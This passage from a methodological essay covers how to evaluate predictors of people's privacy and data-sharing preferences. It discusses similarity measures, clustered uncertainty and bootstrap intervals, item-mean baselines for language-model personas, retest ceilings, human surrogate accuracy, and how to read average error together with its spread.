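| Ivo | 5 | none | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Omar | 5 | 1 point on three questions | 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Lena | 20 | 1 point on four questions | 4 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Measured by the sum, Omar is closer to Ruth than Lena is, even though he disagrees with Ruth on most of their shared questions and Lena agrees with Ruth on 16 out of 20. Dividing the sum by the number of shared questions corrects this.

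However, division alone doesn't correct for chance agreement, so Ivo still comes first. If two people have a 60% chance of giving the same answer to each question, independently of the others, they have an 8% chance of agreeing on all of five questions but only a 0.6% chance of agreeing on all of ten. Most perfect matches will therefore be people with few shared questions. One remedy is to pretend that each pair shares a few extra questions on which they differ by a typical amount. The last column adds five such questions with a difference of 1 point each, so Lena's figure is (4 + 5) / (20 + 5) = 0.36. She now comes first because there is more evidence that she resembles Ruth. The number of extra questions is another setting that the tester chooses using the third set of answers.

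Chance agreement probably mattered in the 2023 experiment. Each participant answered about a fifth of the 825 questions, so two random participants have about 33 in common. Using only 40% of each person's answers reduces this to about five. For two people who both answered the hidden question, a rough calculation gives about six, because they have at least one kind of data in common. The filter therefore often chose neighbours based on little more than the minimum overlap.

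The published errors are still accurate for the filter that Serramia and colleagues built, though a better measure of similarity might reduce them. The flaw could cause more problems on real devices, where one user may have stated three hundred preferences and another only ten. In the survey, everyone answered a similar number of questions, so the overlaps varied less.

### How much evidence 12,007 predictions provide

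The regular version produced 12,007 predictions, but they concern only 347 people. If a person has unusual tastes, the filter will probably be wrong about many of that person's answers, so 35 predictions about one person provide less information than 35 predictions about different people. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with this formula:

effective number = number of predictions / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

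Here m is the number of predictions per person and r is the correlation between the errors for the same person. With m at 34.6 and r at 0.1, the divisor is 4.36, so the 12,007 predictions are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones. If r is 0.3, they are equivalent to about 1,080. Serramia and colleagues don't report r, but their code and the survey data are public, so others could calculate it.

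Treating all the predictions as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.583 to 0.607 for the filter's APD. With r at 0.1, the interval is about twice as wide, from 0.570 to 0.621. The filter's advantage over the average preferences is about 0.45, so it holds with either interval. But the wider interval would matter when comparing two similar filters, such as one that uses summed separation and one that uses average separation. The hard version has only 100 test participants, and the same calculation gives an interval from 0.69 to 0.81.

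More questions per person would have helped very little. If the researchers had hidden twice as many answers from the same 347 people, the effective number would have risen only from about 2,750 to 3,070 with r at 0.1. Testing twice as many people would have doubled it. They could have tested more people without collecting new data by running the experiment five times, each time with a different fifth of the participants as test participants, so that everyone was tested once.

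In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) simulated groups of 100 to 300 related predictions. When the predictions within a group were strongly and uniformly correlated, 95% intervals that treated them as independent often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time, compared with 91% to 96% for intervals that accounted for the grouping. The simulated correlation was much stronger than 0.1, so the effect on preference predictions may be smaller.

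They also tested a model that uses phone sensors to recognise whether someone is walking, sitting or lying down. It scored 0.774 on data from 25 people, compared with a benchmark of 0.755. Treating all observations as independent gave a standard error of 0.004 and strong evidence that the model was better than the benchmark (p < 0.001). Accounting for which observations came from the same person raised the standard error to 0.020, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.181).

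A simple way to get a suitable interval is to resample people instead of predictions. For the 2023 experiment, this would work as follows:

1. Draw 347 people at random from the 347 test participants, putting each one back before the next draw. Some people will come up several times and others not at all.
2. Collect all the distances for each person drawn, and include them twice if the person came up twice.
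3. Calculate the APD and the PSD from these distances.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each measure form its interval.

To compare two predictors, the tester scores both on the same draws and records the difference each time. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) uses this method for 10,302 predictions about 3,434 people. The same principle applies when related results share a prompt instead of a person. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, uses 670 generated answers to 52 prompts. The researchers no longer had the individual judgments needed for resampling, so they calculated the interval as if they had only 52 observations.

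Resampling people shows how much the result might change with other people, but it treats the questions as fixed. Errors on the same question can also be related, for example if the filter misjudges nearly everyone on banking data. If the claim covers new questions, the tester can resample people and questions separately, a method that Owen (2007) calls the pigeonhole bootstrap. If a person is drawn twice and a question three times, the prediction of that person's answer to that question counts six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) points out that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance for such data. Owen's method tends to overestimate it, so the intervals are more likely to be too wide than too narrow. For a claim about new kinds of data, the tester should resample whole kinds of data instead of single questions. The survey has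 only 15 kinds, so even 12,007 predictions provide limited evidence about a new one.

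## Comparing the predictor with simple baselines and with people's own consistency

An APD of 0.3 is excellent for a question that divides people evenly and poor for one on which nearly everyone agrees. To judge an error, a tester needs to know how well a baseline, meaning a rule that ignores the person, would have done on the same answers. The tester also needs to know how well the best possible predictor could do, given that people sometimes answer the same question differently the second time.

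### Four baselines

Random guessing is the weakest baseline for a predictor to beat. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had language models imitate 1,052 American adults on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Random guesses matched 35% of the answers, while giving everyone the most common answer matched 59.3%. A predictor that matched 55% would therefore beat random guessing by 20 percentage points but do worse than giving everyone the most common answer.

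On ordered scales, the usual baseline of this kind is the item mean, which predicts for everyone the average of other people's answers to the item. The averages should come from people like the users. When Park and colleagues took the most common answers from the public 2022 edition of the survey instead of their own sample, the match was 56.3% on the 132 questions the surveys shared.

If the score is the APD, the item median is a fairer rival than the item mean. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, point out that the mean minimises squared errors, while the median minimises absolute ones. Suppose ten people rate an item, and seven answer −1, one answers 0 and two answer 1:

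| Prediction for everyone | APD | PSD | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (−0.5) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Median (−1) | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Switching from the mean to the median cuts the APD by 29% without using any information about the individuals. It also doubles the PSD, because the median is exactly right for seven people and far off for the other three. Something similar probably happened when Park and colleagues tested predictions of choices in economic games. Predicting the average choice gave a mean absolute error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a language model that gave nearly everyone the same answer had an error of 0.24.

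Serramia and colleagues compared their filter with mean ratings but scored both by APD, which put the mean at a disadvantage. The filter's lead in APD might shrink against the median. However, its advantage is real, because it also had the lower RMSE, and no single prediction for everyone can beat the mean on that measure.

The strongest simple baseline adds the person's usual leaning to the item mean. If Ruth's known answers average 0.2 below the item means, this baseline predicts 0.2 below the mean for her next item. A leaning estimated from three or four answers is unreliable, so pulling it towards zero helps, for instance by dividing the sum of her deviations by the number of answers plus five. A predictor that can't beat this baseline may have learned only that some people are stricter than others.

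### Language models against the item mean

*Item-Mean Surrogates*, by Ahn and colleagues, tests whether language models with personas beat the item mean, using predictions from four earlier projects. Twin-2K-500 is a long survey of about 2,000 people, and the Megastudy covers 18 later studies of people who had taken it. ANES is an American election survey, and the paper uses its 2016 data. SocSci210 collects 210 social science experiments. For SocSci210, Ahn and colleagues ran a model that another team had fine-tuned (trained further on examples of the task) and scored it on 40 studies that were not in its training data.

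| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Variation between people explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210 | fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

The accuracies are on scales from 0 to 100, but their definitions differ between rows, so they are comparable only within a row. The item mean is more accurate than the predictor in every row, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. Most of these accuracies depend on absolute differences, so the item median might have had a larger lead. The last column gives the squared correlation between people's real and predicted deviations from the item mean.

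The models did use the personas slightly. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions among Megastudy participants 10,000 times, the variation explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. The models also predicted fairly well which questions get high answers, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and real item means in the Megastudy. Ahn and colleagues call a model with this pattern an item-mean surrogate, because its accuracy comes mostly from predicting people's average answers.

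Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that support using language models in place of human respondents. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six reported an item-mean baseline.

The item mean arguably had an advantage, because it uses other people's answers to the item and the language models didn't. This doesn't matter to a designer who already has a survey, since they can compute the item means from it, and a model that scores below them adds nothing on its own. For a new kind of data, there is no item mean yet, so the appropriate baseline is the same language model without a persona. Comparing the model with and without the persona shows how much of its accuracy comes from the description of the person.

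### Splitting an answer into its parts

A model that explains 5% of people's deviations may be missing real preferences, or the deviations may be mostly random. Repeated answers can separate these explanations. Suppose three people rate two items on a slider, and do so again a month later:

| | Shopping list, first | Shopping list, second | Call history, first | Call history, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
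| Ruth | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Tom | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nadia | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| **Item mean** | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Ruth's two answers about the shopping list average 0.4, which is 0.1 above the item mean. Her answers about the call history average −0.8, or 0.5 below. Taken together, she is 0.2 below the mean, and this is her general leaning. What remains is specific to the question: she is 0.3 more favourable to sharing the shopping list than her leaning would suggest, and 0.3 less favourable to sharing the call history. The rest is noise, which makes her first answer about the shopping list 0.1 higher than her average for that item. The same steps split all six first answers:

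| First answer | = Item mean | + Leaning | + Question-specific part | + Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, shopping list: 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ruth, call history: −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Tom, shopping list: 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Tom, call history: −0.1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Nadia, shopping list: 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Nadia, call history: 0 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

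Tom has no leaning, but the item mean still mispredicts his answers to both questions. Across the six answers, the item mean has an APD of 0.27, and adding each person's leaning lowers it only to 0.23. A predictor can lower the APD further only by accounting for how each person differs on each question.

Ahn and colleagues used 49 Twin-2K-500 questions that participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. Averaging only two answers per person and question leaves some noise, so they estimated the sources of variation with a statistical model that corrects for it. Noise accounted for 38.8% of the variation in people's deviations from the item means. The stable 61.2% consisted of 6.4 percentage points from people's general leaning and 54.8 points from question-specific differences. Adjusting the item mean with a perfect estimate of each person's general leaning would therefore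 reduce its RMSE by only about 3%.

The language model captured about a third of the leanings but only about a tenth of the question-specific differences. A person's own earlier answer to the same question, which the model had not seen, captured 58% of those differences. So the model scored low mostly because it failed to predict consistent preferences, not because participants changed their answers.

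### What other people's answers add

A persona may describe Ruth as 34, cautious with money and fairly introverted. To predict her answer about call histories, a language model has to guess how these traits relate to that question. A method fitted to other people's answers can measure the relation. Ahn and colleagues demonstrated this with ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the facts in a person's record and penalizes large weights. For each question, they fitted the weights on most participants and predicted the deviations of the rest.

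The regression explained two to three times as much of the variation as the language models did, so the records behind the personas contain information that the language models didn't turn into correct predictions. The regression also used other people's answers to the target question, so Ahn and colleagues present it as a reference for what the records can support rather than as a like-for-like comparison. Even with those extra answers, it explained only 15.35% of the variation in Twin-2K-500, about a quarter of the 61.2% that was stable.

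Collaborative filters have the same advantage, but only if people who resemble Ruth on other items also tend to resemble her on call histories. If a filter averaged five people picked at random, its RMSE would be about 10% higher than the item mean's, because an average of five answers is imprecise. Serramia and colleagues' filter clearly beat the item mean, so its neighbours were informative. But it often had the person's answers to nearly identical questions, so this result doesn't show that filters would beat a regression or a language model on the same task.

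Personas can beat simple baselines when they contain information closely related to the question. In Twin-2K-500, the language model's predictions captured question-specific differences that accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variation on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 points on 29 other questions. The stable differences between people were about equally large in both sets of questions.

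Park and colleagues found the same on attitude questions with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Given only demographics, it matched 60.4% of people's answers, barely more than always guessing the most common answer would. With the transcript of a two-hour interview, it matched 69.4%. With both the interview and survey answers, from which the researchers had removed the target questions and close duplicates, it matched 72.8%. Decision trees trained on other participants' answers to the same questions did about as well, matching 72.6%. The full two hours may not be necessary, since the model still matched 67.1% after the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview.

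But the same interviews didn't help with the economic games, where people divided real money. The model's mean absolute error was between 0.27 and 0.29 regardless of what it knew about the person, and guessing the average choice gave an error of 0.28. A detailed persona that predicts opinions well may therefore not help much to predict what people do when something is at stake.

Fine-tuning is a common remedy for weak predictions, and its effect depends on the training examples. In the Megastudy, another team had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers, which widened the spread of its predictions across people from 63% to 93% of the human spread. Although the fine-tuned models gave more varied answers, they matched them to the right people less often. The question-specific differences they captured fell from 4.31 percentage points of the variation to 1.71 in the Megastudy,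 and from 5.67 to 0.52 in Twin-2K-500.

A fine-tuned model may also do well only on the studies it was trained on. One version of the SocSci210 model explained 7.57% of the variation in those studies but only 0.73% in studies it had not seen. On the unseen studies, GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning explained 1.77%. Park and colleagues got better results because they trained on other participants' answers to the target questions. An open-weight model matched 69.0% of answers before this training and 75.2% after. When they trained it with demographics alone, it matched only 62.2%, so the gain required both a detailed record of the person and other people's answers to the question.

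### How often people change their answers

If people give different answers when asked the same question again, no predictor can match them perfectly. Researchers on recommender systems call this limit the magic barrier. In *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, Said, Jain and colleagues (2012) defined it as the lowest error that any recommendation algorithm can be expected to achieve, and estimated it by asking users of a film website to rate films they had already rated. The barrier for RMSE is found by computing the variance of each person's repeated ratings of the same item, averaging these variances over all people and items, and taking the square root.

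Jasberg and Sizov had people rate film trailers several times. Only 35% always gave a trailer the same rating, about half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more. The researchers then scored three simulated recommenders against each round of ratings. The best possible recommender, which predicted each person's average rating, came first in some rounds and last in others. Once predictors are close to the accuracy limit set by people's own inconsistency, their ranking depends partly on which round of ratings is used.

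Some researchers instead try to remove the inconsistent ratings, and *Understand your Users* (2025) proposes a method for this. This may help when training a predictor, but removing inconsistent ratings from the test would be a mistake, because the measured error would be lower than the error users experience.

People's choices also vary when more is at stake than a film rating. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On cases that divided the participants, people departed from their own usual choice 10% to 18% of the time. In the larger of the two studies, they did so at most 1% of the time on cases where nearly everyone agreed. Accidental selections can't explain much of this variation, because participants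 in the larger study had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people and found that they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, more often on cases with more trade-offs. Simple models that predicted the choices had error rates 5% to 16% higher for the least stable participants than for the stable ones. Over the sessions, some participants seemed to take fewer facts about the patients into account, while others seemed to vary at random. Repeating a question once can't show whether Ruth has changed her mind or was tired on one occasion. The difference matters because a norm should follow her latest answer in the first case, but an average of her answers is a better guide in the second.

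People can change their rating of a dilemma without changing their verdict on it. In a study reported in *How stable are moral judgments* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), people rated whether someone in a dilemma should sacrifice some people to save others. When they rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, 49% of ratings had changed, but only 14% had changed enough to alter the judgment. Norms depend mainly on changes in judgment, so a tester should count how often people's repeated answers fall on different sides of the cut-offs between judgments, as well as measure how far apart the answers are.

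Medical wishes can be fairly stable for much longer. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 86% of 85 older people in Granada had the same preferences after 18 months.

A predictor can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them, so the ceiling on its accuracy is higher than the repeat rate, which is often quoted as the ceiling. Suppose Ruth approves of an item 90% of the times she is asked. Two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a predictor that always says she approves will be right 90% of the time. The predictor does better because it avoids the noise in her earlier answer.

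The same applies to distances. If the noise in people's answers is normally distributed, a perfect predictor's APD is about 71% of the average distance between their first and second answers. On a personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, the answers of Park and colleagues' participants changed by an average of 0.30 points after two weeks, so the lowest possible error is probably near 0.21. The best persona-based predictions were off by 0.47, and the sample mean was off by 0.65.

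Correlations need a different conversion again. In Twin-2K-500, people's two sets of deviations correlated at 0.61. An earlier answer therefore explains about 37% of the variation in a later one (0.61 squared), but a predictor without noise could explain 61%, which Ahn and colleagues use as the ceiling.

The smart-assistant survey asked each person each question only once, so nobody can calculate a ceiling for it or tell whether the filter's remaining error is mostly noise or mostly missed preferences. Finding out would require asking some participants the same questions again. An interval of a few weeks seems sensible, since people may remember their answers after a day and may have changed their minds after a year. Averaging each person's two answers would also give testers a better target to compare predictions with. If the answers were as noisy as those in Twin-2K-500, the stable share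 of the variation would rise from 61% with one answer to 76% with the average of two.

### What normalised accuracy hides

Many researchers divide the predictor's score by people's consistency to get a single figure, called normalised accuracy. The first version of Park and colleagues' work, in 2024, became known for reporting that its imitations of people reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This figure can be misread as meaning that the models captured 85% of each person.

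The rewritten version contains the baselines needed to interpret such figures. When its participants answered the same questions again, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Always predicting the most common answer was 59.3% accurate. The third column below divides each predictor's accuracy by 79.5%, and the last shows how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% each predictor covered.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
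|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% | below zero |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Language model with a short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Language model with demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Language model with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Decision trees trained on others' answers | 72.6% | 91% | 66% |
| Language model with interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
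| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |

A rule that ignores the person already has a normalised accuracy of 75%. The model with the interview scores 87%, which is only halfway from that rule to people's own consistency. The figures in the last column are still slightly too high, because the true ceiling is above 79.5%.

In Twin-2K-500, normalised accuracy is even more misleading. The language model reached 89.0% of people's own consistency, less than the item mean's 92.6%, though its score might look like near-perfect imitation without that comparison.

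Park and colleagues also tested whether the model was imitating the individual by comparing its answers with those of a generic simulation that had no information about the person. Given only demographics, the model agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61%. Given the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73%. This check doesn't require item means, so it is useful for new questions.

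### Human surrogates

Another baseline is the prediction of someone who knows the person. Instead of predicting Ruth's preference itself, a smart speaker could ask her partner. The best evidence on how well this works comes from medicine, because relatives often have to decide for patients who can't speak for themselves. In many American states, the law requires them to choose what the patient would have chosen.

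Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, draw on a review of 16 studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined illnesses, and surrogates predicted those choices correctly about 68% of the time. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, accuracy in that review was 79% for the patient's current health but only 58% for scenarios involving dementia. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, reports a median agreement of 71%.

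It is unclear whether surrogates predict more accurately after talking with the patient. In the 16 studies, surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate, and neither were those the patient had chosen. But the later review includes a study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had earlier discussions with the patient were clearly more accurate, and another in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss their values. A focused conversation may help more than a single casual one.

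Shalowitz and colleagues then compared the surrogates with a rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and don't want it otherwise. On the same cases, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both did better than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. The rule used no information about the individual patient, while the surrogates were often close family.

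The simple rule did even better over a longer period. In *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002) asked patients aged 65 and over for their wishes three times in two years. A model based on the most common preferences predicted these wishes better than the patients' surrogates did. But even a baseline like this needs fresh data, because after two years 4 of the model's original 27 predictions no longer qualified and 5 new ones did. Every change was towards refusing treatment.

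High agreement between surrogates and patients can be due entirely to popular answers. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered treatments for a stroke. Surrogates were right 76.5% of the time overall, but in the three scenarios below they did worse than a rule that gives every patient the most common answer:

| Choice | Surrogates right | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|
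| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot-removal procedure or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard trial or taking the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

The study also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance if each kept to their usual mix of answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In the first scenario, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes to the drug, so chance alone would produce 95.1% agreement. Surrogates and patients actually agreed 96% of the time, which is less than a fifth of the way from 95.1% to 100%, so kappa was 0.18. In a fourth scenario, about a different kind of trial, half the surrogates predicted yes and kappa was −0.02.

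A predictor that only matches human surrogates therefore meets a low standard. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports that GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of patients' choices from samples of their earlier ones, and describes this as comparable to surrogates. Its accuracy was 53% with five sample choices and 64% with ten, and further examples helped little. But the surrogates' figures come from other patients and other questions, so the choices may have been easier or harder to predict. A fair comparison would test the model, the surrogates and the method of always guessing the most common answer on the same patients' choices.

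People may also want more from a surrogate than accuracy. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether patients care more about what is decided for them or about who decides it. Ruth might prefer her partner's guess about her voice recordings to a slightly more accurate one from a device, or she might not want her partner to know the question came up.

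## Reading average error and spread together

A predictor that is slightly wrong about everyone needs different treatment from one that is right about most people and badly wrong about a few. Serramia and colleagues therefore read the APD and the PSD together and distinguish four cases. Their advice covers two kinds of threshold for turning predictions into norms. Hard thresholds are the same for every prediction, while variable thresholds depend on something else, such as the predictor's confidence. The table gives an example of each case, with five distances on the scale from −1 to 1.

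| Case | Distances | APD | PSD | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low APD, low PSD | 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Any method will do |
| Low APD, high PSD | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Avoid hard thresholds |
| High APD, low PSD | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | Build no norms, because something is wrong with the formula |
| High APD, high PSD | 0, 0.2, 0.8, 1.4, 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.63 | Gather more data and rebuild the norms later |

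When both figures are low, hard thresholds have the advantage of being easy to explain. When only the PSD is high, the predictions seem accurate but aren't reliable enough, and variable thresholds can stop the device from basing norms on vague predictions. Serramia and colleagues expect a high APD with a low PSD to be rare. When both are high, they suspect the device knows too few of its users' preferences. They still allow norms in this case if the thresholds are variable and the device rebuilds the norms once it has more information.

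### What counts as low

Serramia and colleagues don't say how small an APD or PSD must be to count as low. A fixed cut-off would not suit every question, so it is more useful to compare the APD with the error of a simple baseline, the lowest error possible given people's own inconsistency, and the distance between the thresholds.

The first two comparisons can change how we judge a score. On Twin-2K-500, Ahn and colleagues found that a language model's accuracy looked respectable but was lower than the item mean's, so its error was high. In contrast, the best predictions on Park and colleagues' personality questionnaire removed about 40% of the avoidable error, which is the gap between the sample mean's error and the lowest possible error.

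A predictor can do well on both comparisons and still be too inaccurate for norms. With thresholds at −0.25 and 0.25, an error of 0.5 or more can turn a prohibition into a permission. If 20% of predictions are off by at least 0.5, those errors alone add at least 0.1 to the APD. In general, the share of predictions this far off can't exceed the APD divided by 0.5. With an APD of 0.05, that share is at most 10%, but with an APD of 0.3 it could be as high as 60%.

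Comparing a predictor's PSD with its own APD is more informative than comparing it with a baseline's PSD, because a baseline that is equally wrong about everyone has a PSD of 0. If the signed errors follow a normal distribution around zero, the PSD is about 76% of the APD. If they follow the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution around zero, the PSD equals the APD. A PSD above the APD therefore suggests that many predictions are nearly exact and a few are far off.

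### How the average error limits the spread

The answer scale has two ends, so the APD limits how large the PSD can be. Let R be the largest possible distance, which is 2 on the scale from −1 to 1. Every distance lies between 0 and R, so its square is at most R times the distance. Taking the average over all predictions gives

average of distance² ≤ R × APD

The PSD² is the average of distance² minus APD², so

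PSD ≤ √(APD × (R − APD))

This follows from the Bhatia–Davis inequality, a general limit on the variance of numbers with a known mean, minimum and maximum. With R at 2, the limits are:

| APD | Largest possible PSD |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 |

The PSD reaches the limit only if every prediction is either exactly right or off by the full 2. In a small test, this may be impossible. Ellis (2025), in *The maximum variance of a finite dataset*, gives the example of five numbers between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.1. The inequality allows a standard deviation of 0.3, but the largest they can have is 0.2, when four are 0 and the fifth is 0.5. With thousands of predictions, the difference between the limit and the largest possible PSD is negligible.

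Some of the four cases are therefore harder to reach than others. A predictor with an APD of 0.01 can hardly have a high PSD, but the highest possible PSD rises quickly as APD increases. With an APD of 0.05, one prediction in forty could be off by 2, which means that the device permits something the user completely rejects, or the reverse. An APD above 1 should not occur in practice, because predicting 0 for everyone is never off by more than 1.

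### Why a predictor can be consistently wrong

A high APD with a low PSD can come from a constant offset, which a designer can subtract. Real offsets are rarely constant, but some come close. According to *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), language models underestimated the difficulty of Brazilian exam questions by a nearly uniform amount. Shifting the estimates by a constant reduced the error wherever the offset was large and left the ranking of the questions unchanged. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, simulated an automatic grader whose scores averaged 0.71 points too high on a 1-to-5 scale. With 100 correctly scored examples, two correction methods each brought the average score to within 0.08 points of the correct average.

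Individual predictions can be wrong even when their average is right. Even with 1,500 examples, the simpler of Morandi's two methods left an average error of 0.36 points. A tester should therefore estimate the offset on one set of answers and recalculate the APD and the PSD on another.

The same pattern can come from a divided population. Suppose half of all users answer 1, the other half answer 5, and the predictor gives everyone a 3. Half of the signed errors are +2 and half are −2, which leaves no offset to subtract. Moving the prediction doesn't reduce the APD either:

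| Prediction for everyone | Distances | APD | PSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 for half, 1 for half | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 for half, 0 for half | 2 | 2 |

None of these predictions uses any information about the individual, yet the advice differs across the four cases. The advice is to build no norms if the prediction is 3, but to gather more data if it is 5. The prediction of 3 is also the least harmful, because it is neutral and a device that follows the advice of Serramia and colleagues would make no norm from it. A prediction of 5 permits the action for everyone, including the half who completely reject it. The designer needs information that shows which side a person is on, and without it the device has to ask.

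Few populations split this evenly, but ratings of the comedy *Napoleon Dynamite* are a well-known approximation, since people tended to either love or despise it. Len Bertoni was a leading contestant in a Netflix contest to improve its predictions of how users would rate films. According to a newspaper interview quoted in the blog post *The Napoleon Dynamite Problem*, his predictions for ordinary hits were usually within 0.8 stars, but for this film they were off by 1.2 stars on average.

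Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an opposition index that can help to find such items:

opposition index = 2 × (the smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − the middle share)

On a five-point scale, the low share is the proportion of people who answer 1 or 2, the middle share is those who answer 3, and the high share is those who answer 4 or 5. The index is 1 if half the answers are low and half are high, and 0 if no answers are low or none are high. In one real example, three people rated a joke about Donald Trump and fake news as offensive and three rated it as inoffensive, so its index is 1.

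The index has limits as a test for a divided population. If each of the five answers gets 20%, the index is 0.64 even though there aren't two camps, so the tester should also look at a histogram of the answers. It is also best to calculate the index from real answers, because Zhang and Çöltekin's models, which predicted disagreement from an item's text, often underestimated it where opinions were strongly opposed. A high index doesn't prove that the predictor fails. If Ruth's neighbours are all on her side, a collaborative filter can predict her answer well even though the population is split.

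Plotting the predictions against the real answers helps to identify the cause. With the real answers on the horizontal axis, a constant offset produces a line parallel to the diagonal, and predicting the midpoint for everyone produces a horizontal line. A falling line means that the predictor has reversed the scale. A reversed scale can also produce a high APD with a low PSD, for example if everyone answers 1 or 5 and the predictor always gives the opposite. If the population is split evenly between the two answers, half the signed errors are positive and half are negative, as they are with midpoint predictions, so the plot is needed to distinguish the two cases.

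Morandi measures the relation by fitting a straight line that estimates the real score from the predicted one. If the slope is probably below about 0.3, Morandi advises against further correction, reasoning that the predictions have almost no relation to the real scores. But the slope can also be small if a predictor ranks people correctly and exaggerates the differences between them, so a tester should check the correlation before giving up on the predictor.

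### When more data helps

A predictor with a high APD and a high PSD may not improve as the device learns more preferences, though Serramia and colleagues expect it to. In the example of the divided population, both figures are 2 if the predictor gives everyone a 5, and they stay at 2 no matter how many people answer the question, unless the predictor starts to use what distinguishes the two halves. People's inconsistency can also keep the error high.

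A tester can vary the number of known answers per person to check whether more data would help. If the APD is still falling at the highest number tested, collecting more answers is worthwhile. If it levels off well above the retest limit, the designer needs a different kind of information or a different method.

Variable thresholds are only a partial safeguard until the figures improve. They prevent bad norms if the predictor is less confident where its errors are larger, and that relationship is least certain when the predictions look random.

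### Where the 2023 results belong

Serramia and colleagues don't assign their own filter to one of the four cases. Its APD is low compared with that of the average preferences, though nobody knows how close it is to the retest limit. But its PSD exceeds its APD by 13% in the regular version of the test, 10% in the medium version and 16% in the hard version. For the average preferences, the PSD is only 60% to 68% of the APD, so their errors are much more uniform.

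The filter therefore fits best under low APD and high PSD, where the advice is to avoid hard thresholds. Yet Serramia and colleagues used hard thresholds when they tested their norms on people. They asked new participants 32 questions about sharing data, predicted three further preferences for each participant, and turned these into norms. If a prediction was too neutral for a norm, they replaced it with another. The 47 participants who passed an attention check then rated how appropriate the norms were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each also rated three norms that permitted or prohibited something at random.

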